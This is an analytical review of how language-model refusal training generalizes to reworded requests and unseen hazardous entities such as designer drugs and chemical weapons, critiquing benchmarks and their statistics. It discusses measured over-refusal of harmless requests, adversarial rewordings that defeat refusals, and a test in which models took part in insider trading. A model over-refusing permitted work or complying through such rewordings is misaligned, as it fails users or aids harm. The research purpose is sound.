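Mou and colleagues conclude, fairly, that safety training generalizes poorly from one task to another. But the higher failure rates do not mean that the models became more willing to cause harm. A model that picks the wrong option has not given anyone dangerous instructions. Llama 2 13B refused to choose an option in 44% of its multiple-choice failures, which is closer to over-refusal than to unsafe behaviour. Llama 3 8B did worse than guessing, but its failure rate on multiple choice fell from 66% to 23% when the prompt included three worked examples, so much of its trouble must have been with the format.

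SG-Bench's new formats also go beyond the paraphrase split defined earlier, because they change the requested action. Writing a fraudulent letter is harmful, but judging whether a letter is fraudulent is useful. These formats test whether a model that refuses a request can also recognise the harm in it when asked.

### Separating phrasing from chance

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often this happens by testing Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. For 32% of the prompts, the verdict differed between runs even though the wording never changed. With a second judge, the figure was 27%.

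A test that tries many phrasings and counts any failure can mistake randomness in the model's responses for an effect of wording. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time however the user words it. If a tester tries 20 phrasings once each, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The tester might conclude that one phrasing defeats the refusal, but 20 repeats of the original would have had the same chance of producing an answer. Testers can check for this by running the original as many times as the variants and comparing the rates.

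### Ordinary variation and deliberate evasion

SORRY-Bench includes variants that people usually write without trying to get around a refusal, such as requests with misspellings or in Tamil. It also includes variants that resemble deliberate attempts to get around one, such as rewriting a rejected request until the model complies. It makes sense to score the two kinds separately.

For ordinary variation in phrasing, the useful measure is an average weighted by how often people use each phrasing. For deliberate evasion, the phrasing that the model refuses least often matters more, because a determined user can keep trying. A simple average over all 20 SORRY-Bench variants measures neither, since few people write to chatbots in cipher and an attacker would not pick a style at random.

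Persuasive rewrites are also harder to classify as paraphrases, because some add new information. Under some policies, a claim about who is asking can change the correct response. For example, a model might reasonably tell a self-described pharmacist more about drug interactions than it would tell an anonymous user. In such cases, the label on the original request does not automatically apply to the new version.

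Ordinary variation can cause over-refusal too. Anonto and colleagues compared each harmless prompt that a model refused with the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, using measures such as how predictable the words were to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the researchers' threshold for a serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models can therefore have the same over-refusal rate while one treats similar prompts much less consistently.

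### Do direct refusals teach a shortcut?

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, argue that models fail on new phrasings because a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can attach it to superficial features of the training requests, without using what it learned about harm in pretraining. They call their remedy Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which was also the paper's original title.

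Researchers trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The smaller model then gave harmful responses to only 3.5% of plainly worded requests from other datasets. That rate averaged 61% on four kinds of prompt that earlier researchers had designed to get past refusals. Small grammatical rewordings got past the training about half the time. The smaller model would have scored very well on a test made up only of plain requests.

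The researchers then trained the same models to reason about each request, assess the safety of that reasoning and base the final answer on the assessment. The average failure rate on the four kinds of prompt fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. The drop fits the explanation. A result in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fits it too, since models trained on reasons without refusal statements refused fewer harmless requests.

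But other comparisons in the paper make it doubtful that reasoning is the main reason for the improvement. Two existing methods, which train a model's internal representations and use no examples of reasoning, did better on the same four kinds of prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct failed on 14% of these prompts before the extra training, 8% after training with the reasoning method, and 1–2% after training with either of the other two. In a smaller experiment, training the model to reason without the self-assessment lowered its failure rate on one kind of prompt only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding the self-assessment and the rule that the answer must follow from it lowered the rate to 4.5%.

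Latif and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between reasoning and safety. Turning on reasoning in four Qwen3 models raised the rate of unsafe answers to the original requests at every size, by 2 to 9 percentage points, though the smallest increase could be due to chance. Safety seems to depend more on what a model learns to reason about than on whether it reasons.

Wang and colleagues also argue that refusal-trained models already have the knowledge they need to refuse. When the researchers sampled up to 128 responses to each prompt and kept the best, failures fell sharply. This test is lenient, since a model that refuses a prompt just 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts. The result shows that the models can refuse, but it is weak evidence that they understand why they should.

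The paper gives good evidence that direct refusals of plain requests generalize poorly to disguised ones. The shortcut explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not rule out the simpler explanation that the training data contained too few kinds of phrasing.

### Can a model learn a published prompt individually?

A paraphrase split works only if the phrasings are new to the model, which is hard to guarantee with public tests. All of SG-Bench's requests come from earlier public datasets, and 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 are taken word for word from such datasets. Developers may have trained on any of these requests, which could partly explain why the models tested in SG-Bench almost never failed on the original requests.

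The clearest sign of memorized refusal would be a model that refuses a published prompt but answers new rewordings of it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar gap in guard models. The best one classified 91.0% of published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The new prompts also framed their requests differently, so memorization may not be the cause.

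A more controlled experiment produced the opposite pattern. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a single 2023 prompt that tests whether a model will take part in insider trading. Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, wrote 200 variants of different lengths and ran each 100 times on every model. Llama 3.3 took part in insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, against about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter or longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so with any wording.

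Aithos suggests that exposure to the prompt in training gave the two models a blind spot, but it did not have access to their training data. Exposure may not be the cause, since some older models, whose training data probably predates the prompt, also failed most often at or near the published wording. The prompt became well known because it made GPT-4 misbehave, so it may be unusually good at eliciting this behaviour. Much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure that makes the scenario tempting. In a shorter account, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, the researchers call the cause an open question and point out that training a model to avoid the published scenario should have had the opposite effect.

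The experiment is good evidence that testing a hazard with only one wording can give a badly wrong picture of how a model handles it, but it is not evidence that models memorize refusals to published prompts. To establish memorization, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model, one with the prompts and one without, and test both on the original prompts and on new wordings.

### The case for paraphrase splits

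Paraphrase splits have three advantages over tests with new entities. They are realistic, because people ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model that refuses only the wording in its training data would fail almost immediately. They also take little work to label, because a paraphrase calls for the same response as the original, and nobody has to decide whether a new substance or program is dangerous enough to refuse. Finally, each paraphrase can be compared with its original, so a difference in refusal cannot come from one hazard being more obscure than another.

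There is also an argument that tests with new phrasings cover most of the hazards that matter. The hazards that could cause mass casualties may be few enough to list, and governments already keep lists of controlled chemicals and pathogens. If a developer trains the model on every item and it refuses requests about all of them, however they are worded, it may matter little whether the model has learned a general concept of hazard or only a list of banned items.

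This is a reasonable argument for testing listed hazards very thoroughly, but it depends on the list being complete, which a paraphrase split cannot check. With 50 listed substances, a blocklist refuser gets every item right whether the test has 20 phrasings of each or 1,000. More phrasings make the estimate for those 50 substances more precise but provide no information about substances that aren't on the list.

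How much this matters depends on how often harmful requests fall outside the list:

overall failure rate = (1 − *u*) · *f*(listed) + *u* · *f*(unlisted)

Here *u* is the share of harmful requests that involve an unlisted entity, and each *f* is the failure rate for listed or unlisted entities. Suppose *u* is 5%, and a model fails on 1% of requests about listed entities and 90% of requests about unlisted ones. The overall failure rate is then about 5.5%, and more than four-fifths of the failures involve unlisted entities. The paraphrase split tests only listed entities, so the developer would see a failure rate of 1%.

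## When training data is known, does refusal carry over to new entities?

Testers need to know what a model's safety training contained to find out how the model treats hazards that were missing from it. Commercial developers seldom publish that data, but researchers who train a model themselves can choose which entities it learns to refuse and which to hold out for testing. Few published studies do this. The most thorough uses harmless topics, and a newer one uses hazardous molecules. In both, the models learned to refuse requests about many entities outside the training data, but they also refused requests they should have answered.

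### Teaching a model to refuse rivers

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) introduces SELECT, a test in which models learn to refuse questions about ordinary topics such as rivers. Using harmless topics makes it easier to tell where a refusal comes from. Most chatbots have already learned to refuse some questions about weapons, so if a model refuses a question about a weapon that the new training didn't cover, a researcher can't tell whether the refusal comes from the new training or the old. Presumably no developer has already taught a model to refuse questions about rivers.

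The topics come from YAGO, a public knowledge graph, which is a database of relations between things, such as that the Nile is a river and that a river is a body of water. The researchers started from five broad concepts (products, people, places, organizations and creative works) and followed the "is a" links downward for up to six levels, which gave them 394 concepts. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each concept, and the researchers used 20 for training and 30 for testing.

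In each experiment, one concept is the target that the model should refuse. If the target is rivers, the model should also refuse questions about the Nile, which is a descendant of the target. It should still answer questions about oceans, a sibling of rivers because both are bodies of water, and about bodies of water in general, an ancestor. SELECT has three measures:

- Abstention rate: the share of questions about the target that the model refuses.
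- Generalization: the share of questions about the target's descendants that the model refuses.
- Specificity: the share of questions about the target's siblings and ancestors that the model answers.

A model that refuses only questions containing the word "river" will have a high abstention rate but may still answer "Where does the Nile begin?" If a model refuses everything, its refusals generalize perfectly, but its specificity is zero.

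Vasisht and colleagues compared five ways of making a model refuse:

- Instruction: the prompt names the concept and tells the model to refuse questions about it.
- Instruction with examples: the prompt also contains six worked examples with reasoning.
- Activation steering: the researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that marks questions about the concept. When a new question matches the pattern, they push the activity towards refusal.
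- Fine-tuning: the model trains on refusals of questions about the concept and normal answers to other questions.
- Fine-tuning with preference training: the model then also trains on pairs of responses, one of which it should prefer.

The table shows the published results averaged over models. The first two rows cover six models, and the others cover only the four open ones, because steering and fine-tuning require access to a model's weights.

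| Technique | Questions about descendants among the examples | Target refused | Descendants refused | Siblings and ancestors answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | 74.2% | 51.0% | 84.7% |
| Instruction with examples | 2 | 94.0% | 73.1% | 74.9% |
| Activation steering | 5 | 87.2% | 60.7% | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 86.7% | 79.4% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning with preference training | 20 | 63.1% | 46.1% | 85.1% |

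Most combinations of technique and model refused more than 80% of questions about the target. The refusal rate for descendants was 19 percentage points lower on average, and it fell with distance from the target. With the three techniques that leave the weights unchanged, Llama 3.1's refusal rate was 20–60% lower for descendants five steps below the target than for those one step below.

A small part of the average drop may come from comparing different sets of concepts. Of the 394 concepts, 290 have no narrower concepts below them, so they have an abstention rate but no generalization rate. Abstention rates were also higher for narrower concepts, by about 7% at the fifth level compared with the first.

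### Did fine-tuning generalize better?

Fine-tuning lost 7 points between the target and its descendants, while the first three techniques lost 21 to 26. Vasisht and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning when refusal must extend to new forms of misuse.

However, the fine-tuning data contained 20 questions about descendants as well as 20 about the target. The test used different questions, but neither the paper nor its appendix mentions excluding those descendants from it. This matters most for narrow concepts such as rivers, since SELECT has at most five individual rivers. If the 20 training questions are a random selection from those about five rivers, the chance that a particular river gets none is about 1%. The model would then have learned to refuse questions about the Nile before being tested on it in new words, which makes the test a paraphrase split. A broad concept such as places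 has dozens of descendants, many of which would be new, but the published average combines narrow and broad concepts.

The plain instruction gives the cleanest evidence because it names the target and includes no examples. GPT-4o refused 97.9% of questions about the target and 69.2% of those about its descendants, while answering 95.3% of those about siblings and ancestors. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell similarly, from 97.4% for the target to 72.6% for its descendants. Steering and the worked examples give nearly clean evidence for broad concepts, but for a concept with five descendants they could involve a large share of the test.

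The cleanest technique is also the least like safety training, because it tests whether a model can apply a rule it has just read in its prompt. The rule in SELECT is also a little ambiguous, since the model is supposed to answer normally only when a question is unrelated to the concept. A question about bodies of water is arguably related to rivers, so some of the refusals that lower specificity may be reasonable.

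There is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning recognises new entities better than steering. The fine-tuned models refused 79.4% of questions about descendants, but also 30.8% of those about siblings and ancestors, a difference of 48.6 points. Steering the same four models gave a difference of 47.1 points. The two techniques therefore separated descendants from siblings and ancestors about equally well, even though fine-tuning had more examples of descendants. The smaller drop with fine-tuning may mostly be because it makes models more likely to refuse in general.

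Better-chosen training data can improve this trade-off. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse a harmful part of a political topic while answering the rest. Adding training examples from both sides of the boundary cut the refusal rate on held-out harmless requests from 33% to 4%. The refusal rate on held-out harmful requests fell less, from 92% to 88%.

### From category to member, or from member to member

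SELECT gives the model a category and tests it on the members. In safety training, the model often has to do the reverse and infer from examples of hazards A and B that it should also refuse C. SELECT would count a similar inference, from refusing rivers to refusing oceans, as an error, because the model is supposed to answer questions about siblings of the target. Its results are therefore good evidence about how consistently models apply a category they know by name, but weaker evidence about whether they can infer the category from examples.

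Harmless topics may also make the task harder than real hazards would. Nothing about the Nile suggests that a model should refuse to discuss it. But pretraining text that mentions a nerve agent will usually describe it as dangerous, and earlier training may have given the model a general tendency to refuse dangerous things. A tester therefore cannot use SELECT's 19-point drop to estimate the drop for hazardous entities.

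### Did the models know that the Nile is a river?

A model might answer a question about a descendant because it doesn't know that the descendant belongs to the target. To check this, Vasisht and colleagues took every parent and child in the hierarchy and asked each model whether it was true or false that one was an instance, subtype or category of the other. For most models and techniques, the model was wrong about the relation in only about 35% of the generalization failures. In the rest, it correctly identified a relation such as "the Nile is a river" but still answered the question.

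This is fairly strong evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. The 35% figure may be too high, since a model that was wrong about a relation might have answered the question anyway. But it could also be too low. The researchers describe asking only about real parents and children, so a model that tends to answer "true" would appear to know everything. Adding false pairs, such as the Nile and novels, would reveal that tendency.

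Rarity does not seem to explain the failures either. The researchers counted how often each concept and its descendants occur in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. For most models and techniques, the counts correlated only weakly or moderately with how well refusal worked.

Ignorance could matter more for hazards, whose names are often technical. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares guard models that screen for biosecurity risks. One with biomedical pretraining detected 98.9% of risky prompts, while a model of the same size with general pretraining detected 97.5%. When the researchers removed keywords from the prompts, the biomedical model detected 80%, compared with 54% for a smaller general model. The size difference may explain some of that gap, and the researchers removed keywords instead of holding entities out. Still, the results suggest that knowledge of a field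 helps most when a prompt contains no familiar word that reveals the danger.

### Refusing a combination

SELECT also has 156 combined concepts, such as "water bodies in England". A model with this refusal target should refuse questions about rivers in London but answer questions about England in general, water bodies in Africa or rivers in Egypt. These targets are closer to those in real safety training, because a dangerous request usually combines an entity with an action.

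Combinations were harder for the models than single concepts. Refusal of the target was 3.4% lower on average, and although generalization rose by 9%, specificity fell by 5–29%. Fine-tuned models refused 90% of questions about descendants, compared with 83% for the target itself, and answered only 48% of those about siblings and ancestors. Even GPT-4o, given only the plain instruction, answered 75% of the questions about siblings and ancestors, down from 95% for single concepts.

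Many of these models seem to have responded to only one half of the combination. A safety-trained model would make the equivalent mistake if it refused every question about a dangerous substance, or every question about how to make something.

### Hazardous molecules on both sides of the split

SafeMolBench, a test for chemistry models, checks for both mistakes and keeps the hazardous molecules in its test out of the training data. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 618 molecules from regulators' lists and earlier safety studies: 291 controlled drugs, 264 chemical weapons and poisons, and 63 explosives. They split the molecules about 8:1:1 between training, validation and testing. They kept all requests about a molecule in the same part, so the model trained on 517 hazardous molecules and was tested on 50 others.

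The test has three subsets:

- 100 harmful requests, two for each molecule, which ask for an experimental procedure to make it.
- 100 allowed requests about the same molecules, which involve other chemistry tasks.
- 122 requests for experimental procedures to make harmless molecules.

The training data contained all three kinds in similar numbers. The main experiment used Omni-Mol v2, a chemistry model that accepts input in two forms. For each form, the table gives one figure before safety training and one after. A harmful request counts as attempted if the model makes a real effort to help, according to GPT-4o and a manual review.

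| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests attempted | 50% / 92% | 0% / 2% |
| Allowed requests about hazardous molecules refused | 2% / 5% | 1% / 1% |
| Procedures for harmless molecules refused | 0% / 0% | 16% / 11% |

Refusal evidently carried over to molecules that were not in the new training data, although 50 molecules are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. The training also made the model refuse some procedures for harmless molecules, which it had never done before.

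The first row alone would not show what the model had learned. A model that refused only requests about molecules on a list would fail on the harmful requests, because none of the 50 molecules was on its list. But a model that refused any request about a molecule resembling a listed one would pass that test. Only the second subset would show the problem, because the model would also refuse harmless tasks with those molecules. The trained model refused just 1% of the allowed requests.

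The third subset, which contains requests for harmless molecules' procedures, tests whether a model refuses because of a request's template. A model that had learned to refuse all requests for procedures would score perfectly on the first two subsets, since none of the allowed requests is for a procedure, but it would refuse everything in the third. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general model that the researchers tested for comparison, attempted none of the harmful requests, but it also refused all the harmless procedures and 37% of the allowed requests.

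The trained chemistry model's refusals clearly depended on both the molecule and the task. But the rise in over-refusal shows that the task also had some influence regardless of the molecule. Training on more of the data also tended to increase refusals of harmless procedures.

### New molecules and new instructions together

In the main experiment, the test reused the instructions from training. The researchers also replaced the instructions in the first and third subsets with six unseen ones, so that the molecule and the phrasing were both new. The share of harmful requests the model attempted fell from 14% before training to 1% after in one input form, and from 85% to 4% in the other.

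The model passed the harmful half of this test, which is harder than most, but it refused 30% of harmless procedures in one form and 25% in the other, about twice the share it refused with familiar instructions. Perhaps the model refuses by default when it recognises a request for a procedure but not the exact wording. The researchers looked for a cause of over-refusal with the familiar instructions but did not find one. The harmless molecules that the model refused were only slightly more similar to hazardous molecules in the training data than the ones it accepted (average scores of 0.28 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two familiar instructions also led to similar numbers of refusals.

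Refusal carried over between the two forms of input in only one direction. When the researchers trained the model on the first form alone, it still attempted harmful requests in the second about as often as before. When they trained it on the second form alone, refusal carried over to the first, but the model also refused three-quarters of the harmless procedures in that form.

The method's special components, including one that teaches the model to label molecules as hazardous and requests as seeking a procedure, made little difference to how it handled harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also reduced attempts to answer them to zero in both forms, with refusal rates of 18% and 15% on harmless procedures. The drop in attempts probably came mostly from the mix of harmful, allowed and harmless examples.

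The results were less encouraging for a second chemistry model, ReactXT. Attempts fell from 83% to 9% in one form and from 46% to 12% in the other, but refusals of harmless procedures rose from at most 1% to 38% and 35%. The researchers give no results for this model on allowed requests, so the model may be using a loose blocklist.

### What else could separate the harmful requests?

The model could also have passed the test by recognising how the researchers built the requests, without judging the hazard of a new molecule. Each request for a procedure lists the reactants, catalysts and solvents as well as the product. The researchers used software to predict these ingredients for hazardous molecules, but took complete examples from Omni-Mol's original data for harmless ones. If the software tends to list ingredients in a recognisable way, the model could have learned to refuse its output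 whatever the product. Running the harmless molecules through the same software would fix this.

Alternatively, the test molecules may not have been entirely new to the model. Omni-Mol v2 already declined half the harmful requests in one input form before the researchers trained it, so earlier safety training may have covered some of these molecules. A split can only keep entities out of the training that the researchers control. This is why SELECT's use of harmless topics is valuable, even though those topics are unlike real hazards.

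### How different is a new molecule?

SafeMolBench assigns each molecule to training or testing individually. Many controlled drugs are small variations on one another, so closely related molecules can end up in both sets, as in the drug-discovery datasets described earlier.

Evidence from outside language models suggests that this could matter a great deal. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens requests to chemistry tools, and tests its molecular part on compounds that US regulators had added to the controlled list. For each date of addition, the screen compared the new compound only with compounds from earlier dates, using structure and simple physical properties. The researchers set the screen so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary compounds.

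| Type of newly controlled compound | Detected |
|---|---|
| Core structure already on the list | 57 of 58 (98.3%) |
| New core structure | 33 of 49 (67.3%) |

Nearly all the failures involved new core structures, so a random split with many familiar structures would have hidden most of the problem. Another 25 compounds could not be scored because they came too early, when the list did not yet have enough references.

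The researchers then added predictions of how strongly each compound acts on 12 human proteins. These predictions are closer to a hazard concept because they concern what a compound does and not just what it looks like. Adding them did not improve the screen, which detected 89 of the 107 compounds instead of 90 with the same allowance for false alarms. The researchers had few inactive compounds to check some of the predictions against, so the result is stronger evidence that a drug's effects are hard to predict than that predicting them isn't useful.

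The screen is a numerical tool that does not refuse in words, so its failure rate does not apply to a language model. A language model may know from its pretraining text that a compound with an unusual structure is a drug. But the comparison shows a gap in the SafeMolBench results, which do not separate test molecules with familiar core structures from those with new ones.

*SafeBench-Seq* (2025), a test for software that screens proteins for hazards, uses the same kind of split. It groups proteins by sequence similarity and holds out whole groups, so a test protein shares at most about 40% of its sequence with proteins in other groups. Replaying history, as Shao and colleagues did, has the different advantage of presenting new hazards in the order they appeared, including the occasional one unlike anything before it.

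### A large chemistry test without new compounds

LibraChemQA at first resembles another test with new entities because it uses long lists of compounds. In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for instructions to make each of 633 restricted and 633 legitimate compounds. GPT then rephrased the requests. The model should refuse requests for the restricted compounds and help with the others.

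The test uses the same 1,266 compounds as the training data in newly rephrased requests, so it is a paraphrase split. Every request asks for the same thing, so the correct response depends only on the compound. A model that memorized the 633 restricted names and refused any request containing one would get every item right.

After this training, Llama 2 blocked 96.1% of requests about restricted compounds, up from 94.6%, and helped with 63.7% of requests about legitimate ones, up from 48.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore on legitimate compounds, all of which the model had seen in training with an instruction to help.

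The scoring adds further uncertainty because it counts a response as blocked if a GPT judge finds no method in it or if it contains a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous". A response with complete instructions and a safety warning would count as blocked. This could make the model look safer on restricted compounds and less helpful on legitimate ones than it is.

Another of the study's experiments is more informative about entities. When Zhang and colleagues left the legitimate compounds out of training, the model refused most requests about them. It had seen hundreds of different compounds, but only in requests it should refuse, so nothing in the data discouraged it from using the request template as its cue to refuse. That cue would have produced an excellent score on any set of new hazardous compounds. To convert LibraChemQA into an entity split, the researchers would only have to keep a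 fifth of the compounds in each list out of training and test the model on those.

### One word or many

The number of entities in training may affect whether a model learns to refuse a name or something broader. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), image generators that had learned to refuse a single harmless concept by its usual name almost never refused it under a rare one. The exception was one of several copies trained the same way, which suggests that a tester should repeat the training before drawing conclusions.

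*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) reports much better results with more varied training. The researchers took an image model that highlights whatever a word refers to and taught it to refuse words with nothing to highlight, because they name either an invisible trait, such as nationality, or an object that is not in the picture. They trained it on 152 words from 11 categories. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.976 for new words from those categories and 0.977 for words from five new categories.

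The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of variety. A direct test would train copies of one model on 1, 10, 100 and 500 hazardous entities, keeping the total number of examples the same, and measure refusal on the same unseen entities. If the copies trained on more entities refused more of the unseen ones, with no change in over-refusal, the variety of entities would be responsible.

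## How can unseen entities be tested when the training data is secret?

Without access to a commercial model's safety training data, outside testers cannot build a true entity split. Instead, they usually choose a property that anyone can look up, such as whether a substance is on an official list, and assume that entities with this property were more likely to appear in safety training. They then compare refusal rates for entities with and without it.

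In an August 2026 comparison, several leading models refused far fewer requests about designer drugs than about officially listed substances. The models may have memorized the listed substances, but other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

### Three substitutes and their assumptions

A tester who compares officially listed substances with unlisted ones assumes that developers used the official lists to write their safety data. This is plausible because the lists are public and save developers from deciding what counts as dangerous. The tester also assumes that requests about unlisted substances deserve refusal just as much. This is often doubtful because official lists are partly a matter of convention, and a model that helps with a legal substance may be following a sensible policy.

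A tester can also compare famous hazards with obscure ones, assuming that people who write training examples think of the famous ones first. The tester can estimate fame by counting how often a name occurs in public text, as Vasisht and colleagues did for topics such as rivers. But a model may answer a question about an obscure poison just because it does not know that the substance is poisonous.

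Hazards that experts recognised only after a model's training ended offer the best guarantee, because nobody could have labelled them as dangerous in the training data. The relevant date is the end of safety training, which may be later than the developer's published knowledge cutoff. A newly recognised hazard may also be an old substance that chemistry journals had described for decades before anyone began to misuse it.

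Some testers instead include a wide range of entities. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal test for biology, has prompts on many types of biological agent so that a model cannot do well by overfitting to a few pathogens. A wider range makes it less likely that safety training covered everything in the test, but the tester still doesn't know which items were new to the model.

Even a good substitute sorts the entities imperfectly. Suppose that a share *s*(listed) of the listed test entities and a share *s*(unlisted) of the others appeared in safety training. If the model refuses a fraction *r*(seen) of requests about entities from training and *r*(unseen) of requests about the rest, then:

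observed gap = (*s*(listed) − *s*(unlisted)) · (*r*(seen) − *r*(unseen))

If 90% of the listed entities and 30% of the unlisted ones were in training, a true gap of 50 percentage points between trained and untrained entities would appear as a gap of 30 between listed and unlisted ones. Comparing listed with unlisted entities therefore understates the true gap, as long as the two groups are alike in every other way. If they also differ in danger or obscurity, the comparison could overstate or understate it. A gap of zero may mean that the model generalized well or that the developer trained it on both groups equally.

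### Listed substances and designer drugs

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tests how language models handle several kinds of chemistry task. The authors work at Onepot AI, a company that automates laboratory chemistry. They ran one part of the benchmark, SynthRefusal, on 11 models. It consists of requests for a way to make a given molecule.

The main set contains 282 molecules in six groups: 50 harmless substances, 50 that sports authorities ban, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 chemical weapons and 50 drugs that US law controls under Schedules I to IV. The researchers gave each molecule in up to four notations: its common name, its number in the CAS registry of chemicals, and two ways of writing its structure as a line of text, SMILES and InChI.

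A second set contains 201 designer drugs from a list on Wikipedia. Chemists typically create a designer drug by altering a controlled drug enough that the law no longer covers it, while keeping its effects. Eight of the eleven classes in the set consist mostly of such variants, including synthetic cannabinoids, stimulants and psychedelics. The other three contain enhancement products that are not controlled substances: nootropics, taken to improve thinking; PDE5 inhibitors, such as Viagra; and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The researchers gave these molecules only as SMILES strings.

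They sorted the responses into five outcomes:

- Clean refusal: the model declines without revealing useful chemistry.
- Produced answer: the model answers the request.
- Partial disclosure: the model refuses in the end, or a safety filter stops it, but only after it has revealed relevant chemistry.
- Target not identified: the model cannot work out which molecule the request is about.
- Target misidentified: the model confidently answers about a different molecule.

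The refusal rate is the number of clean refusals divided by the total number of clean refusals and produced answers. It excludes unidentified molecules, which makes sense because a response based on the wrong substance doesn't show how the model treats the right one. It also excludes partial disclosures, which can make a model look more cautious than it is. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had a refusal rate of 54% on poisons at its highest reasoning effort, but 43% of its responses were partial disclosures. Clean refusals therefore made up only about 31% (0.54 × 0.57) of its responses about poisons it had identified.

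### An index that cancels

Wang and colleagues combine caution and helpfulness in what they call an alignment index:

*A* = √(*c* · *q*)

Here *c* is the share of harmless targets that the model helps with, and *q* is its average refusal rate over the other groups. There is one index for the five listed groups and another for the eleven classes of designer drug. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly all the listed targets but also about 95% of the harmless ones, so its index was about 23%. A model that refused half of all requests at random would score 50%, a useful baseline for the other scores.

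The factor *c* matters in practice because caution and over-refusal can rise together. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, models that refused more of the constructed threats also refused more routine research (correlation 0.91).

GPT-5.5 had the highest index on the listed targets, about 85%, but only about 67% on the designer drugs. Claude Fable 5 fell only from about 84% to 80%. Both indices use the same 50 harmless molecules, so *c* is the same in each and cancels when we divide one by the other:

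*q*(designer) / *q*(listed) = (*A*(designer) / *A*(listed))²

GPT-5.5 refused designer drugs about 62% as often as listed targets ((67/85)² ≈ 0.62), and Fable 5 refused them about 91% as often ((80/84)² ≈ 0.91). Because of the square root, the indices make both drops look smaller than they are. GPT-5.5's index fell by about a fifth, while its refusal rate fell by nearly two-fifths.

The published refusal rates allow the same comparison for other models. The table gives averages over three levels of reasoning effort, for molecules written as SMILES strings. The designer-drug figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are calculated from the ratios above, and the other two are averages of the rates for the eleven classes.

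| Model | Listed targets refused | Designer drugs refused | Designer rate as a share of listed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 22% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 10% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 receives the most attention in the paper, but the drop was steeper for two other models.

We can calculate *c* from the index and the refusal rates. For GPT-5.5 it is 0.85²/0.77, or about 0.94, so the model refused about 6% of the harmless molecules. For Fable 5 it is about 0.8, so that model refused about a fifth of them. The two models made quite different errors despite having nearly the same index on listed targets, and Fable 5's success with designer drugs may come partly from refusing chemistry requests more readily in general.

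### Did the models memorize the listed substances?

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may have scored well on listed targets more because it recognized known molecules than because it assessed their risk. That would make it close to a blocklist refuser. Before accepting this, we should check whether the two sets differ in ways that would also affect a model with a hazard concept.

One difference is that refusal is not clearly right for every designer drug. Some policies would allow a model to help with the three unscheduled classes, which make up 3/11 of the average. The table shows these classes separately from the others and includes the scheduled drugs for comparison, all at high reasoning effort. The figures for designer drugs are unweighted averages over classes.

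| Targets | GPT-5.5 refused | Claude Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Schedules I–IV | 97% | 97% |
| Designer drugs, eight classes related to controlled drugs | 69% | 85% |
| Designer drugs, three unscheduled classes | 21% | 84% |

The unscheduled classes account for about half of GPT-5.5's drop. It refused about 56% of requests across all eleven classes, and 69% when the three unscheduled ones are excluded. Its refusal rate for all listed targets in the same notation was 81%, so excluding those three classes cuts the gap from 25 points to 12.

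But removing the doubtful cases from only one side would be unfair, because the listed set has them too. It includes substances that sports authorities ban, many of which are ordinary medicines, and GPT-5.5 refused just 42% of those. The fairest comparison is between scheduled drugs and the designer drugs that imitate them, where the gap is 28 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Fable 5. The figures for scheduled drugs are averages over all four notations, which could account for a few of those points but not for most of GPT-5.5's gap.

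The sets also differ in danger. Chemical weapons and explosives can kill many people at once, while most designer drugs mainly harm the people who take them, so a model that refuses more often when the hazard is greater might refuse fewer requests about designer drugs. Some models do seem to follow this pattern with listed drugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 87% of requests about drugs in Schedule I, the strictest category, but only 21% of those about drugs in Schedule IV, which includes widely prescribed sedatives. These sedatives are well known and officially listed, so the low rate can't be explained by their being obscure or unlisted.

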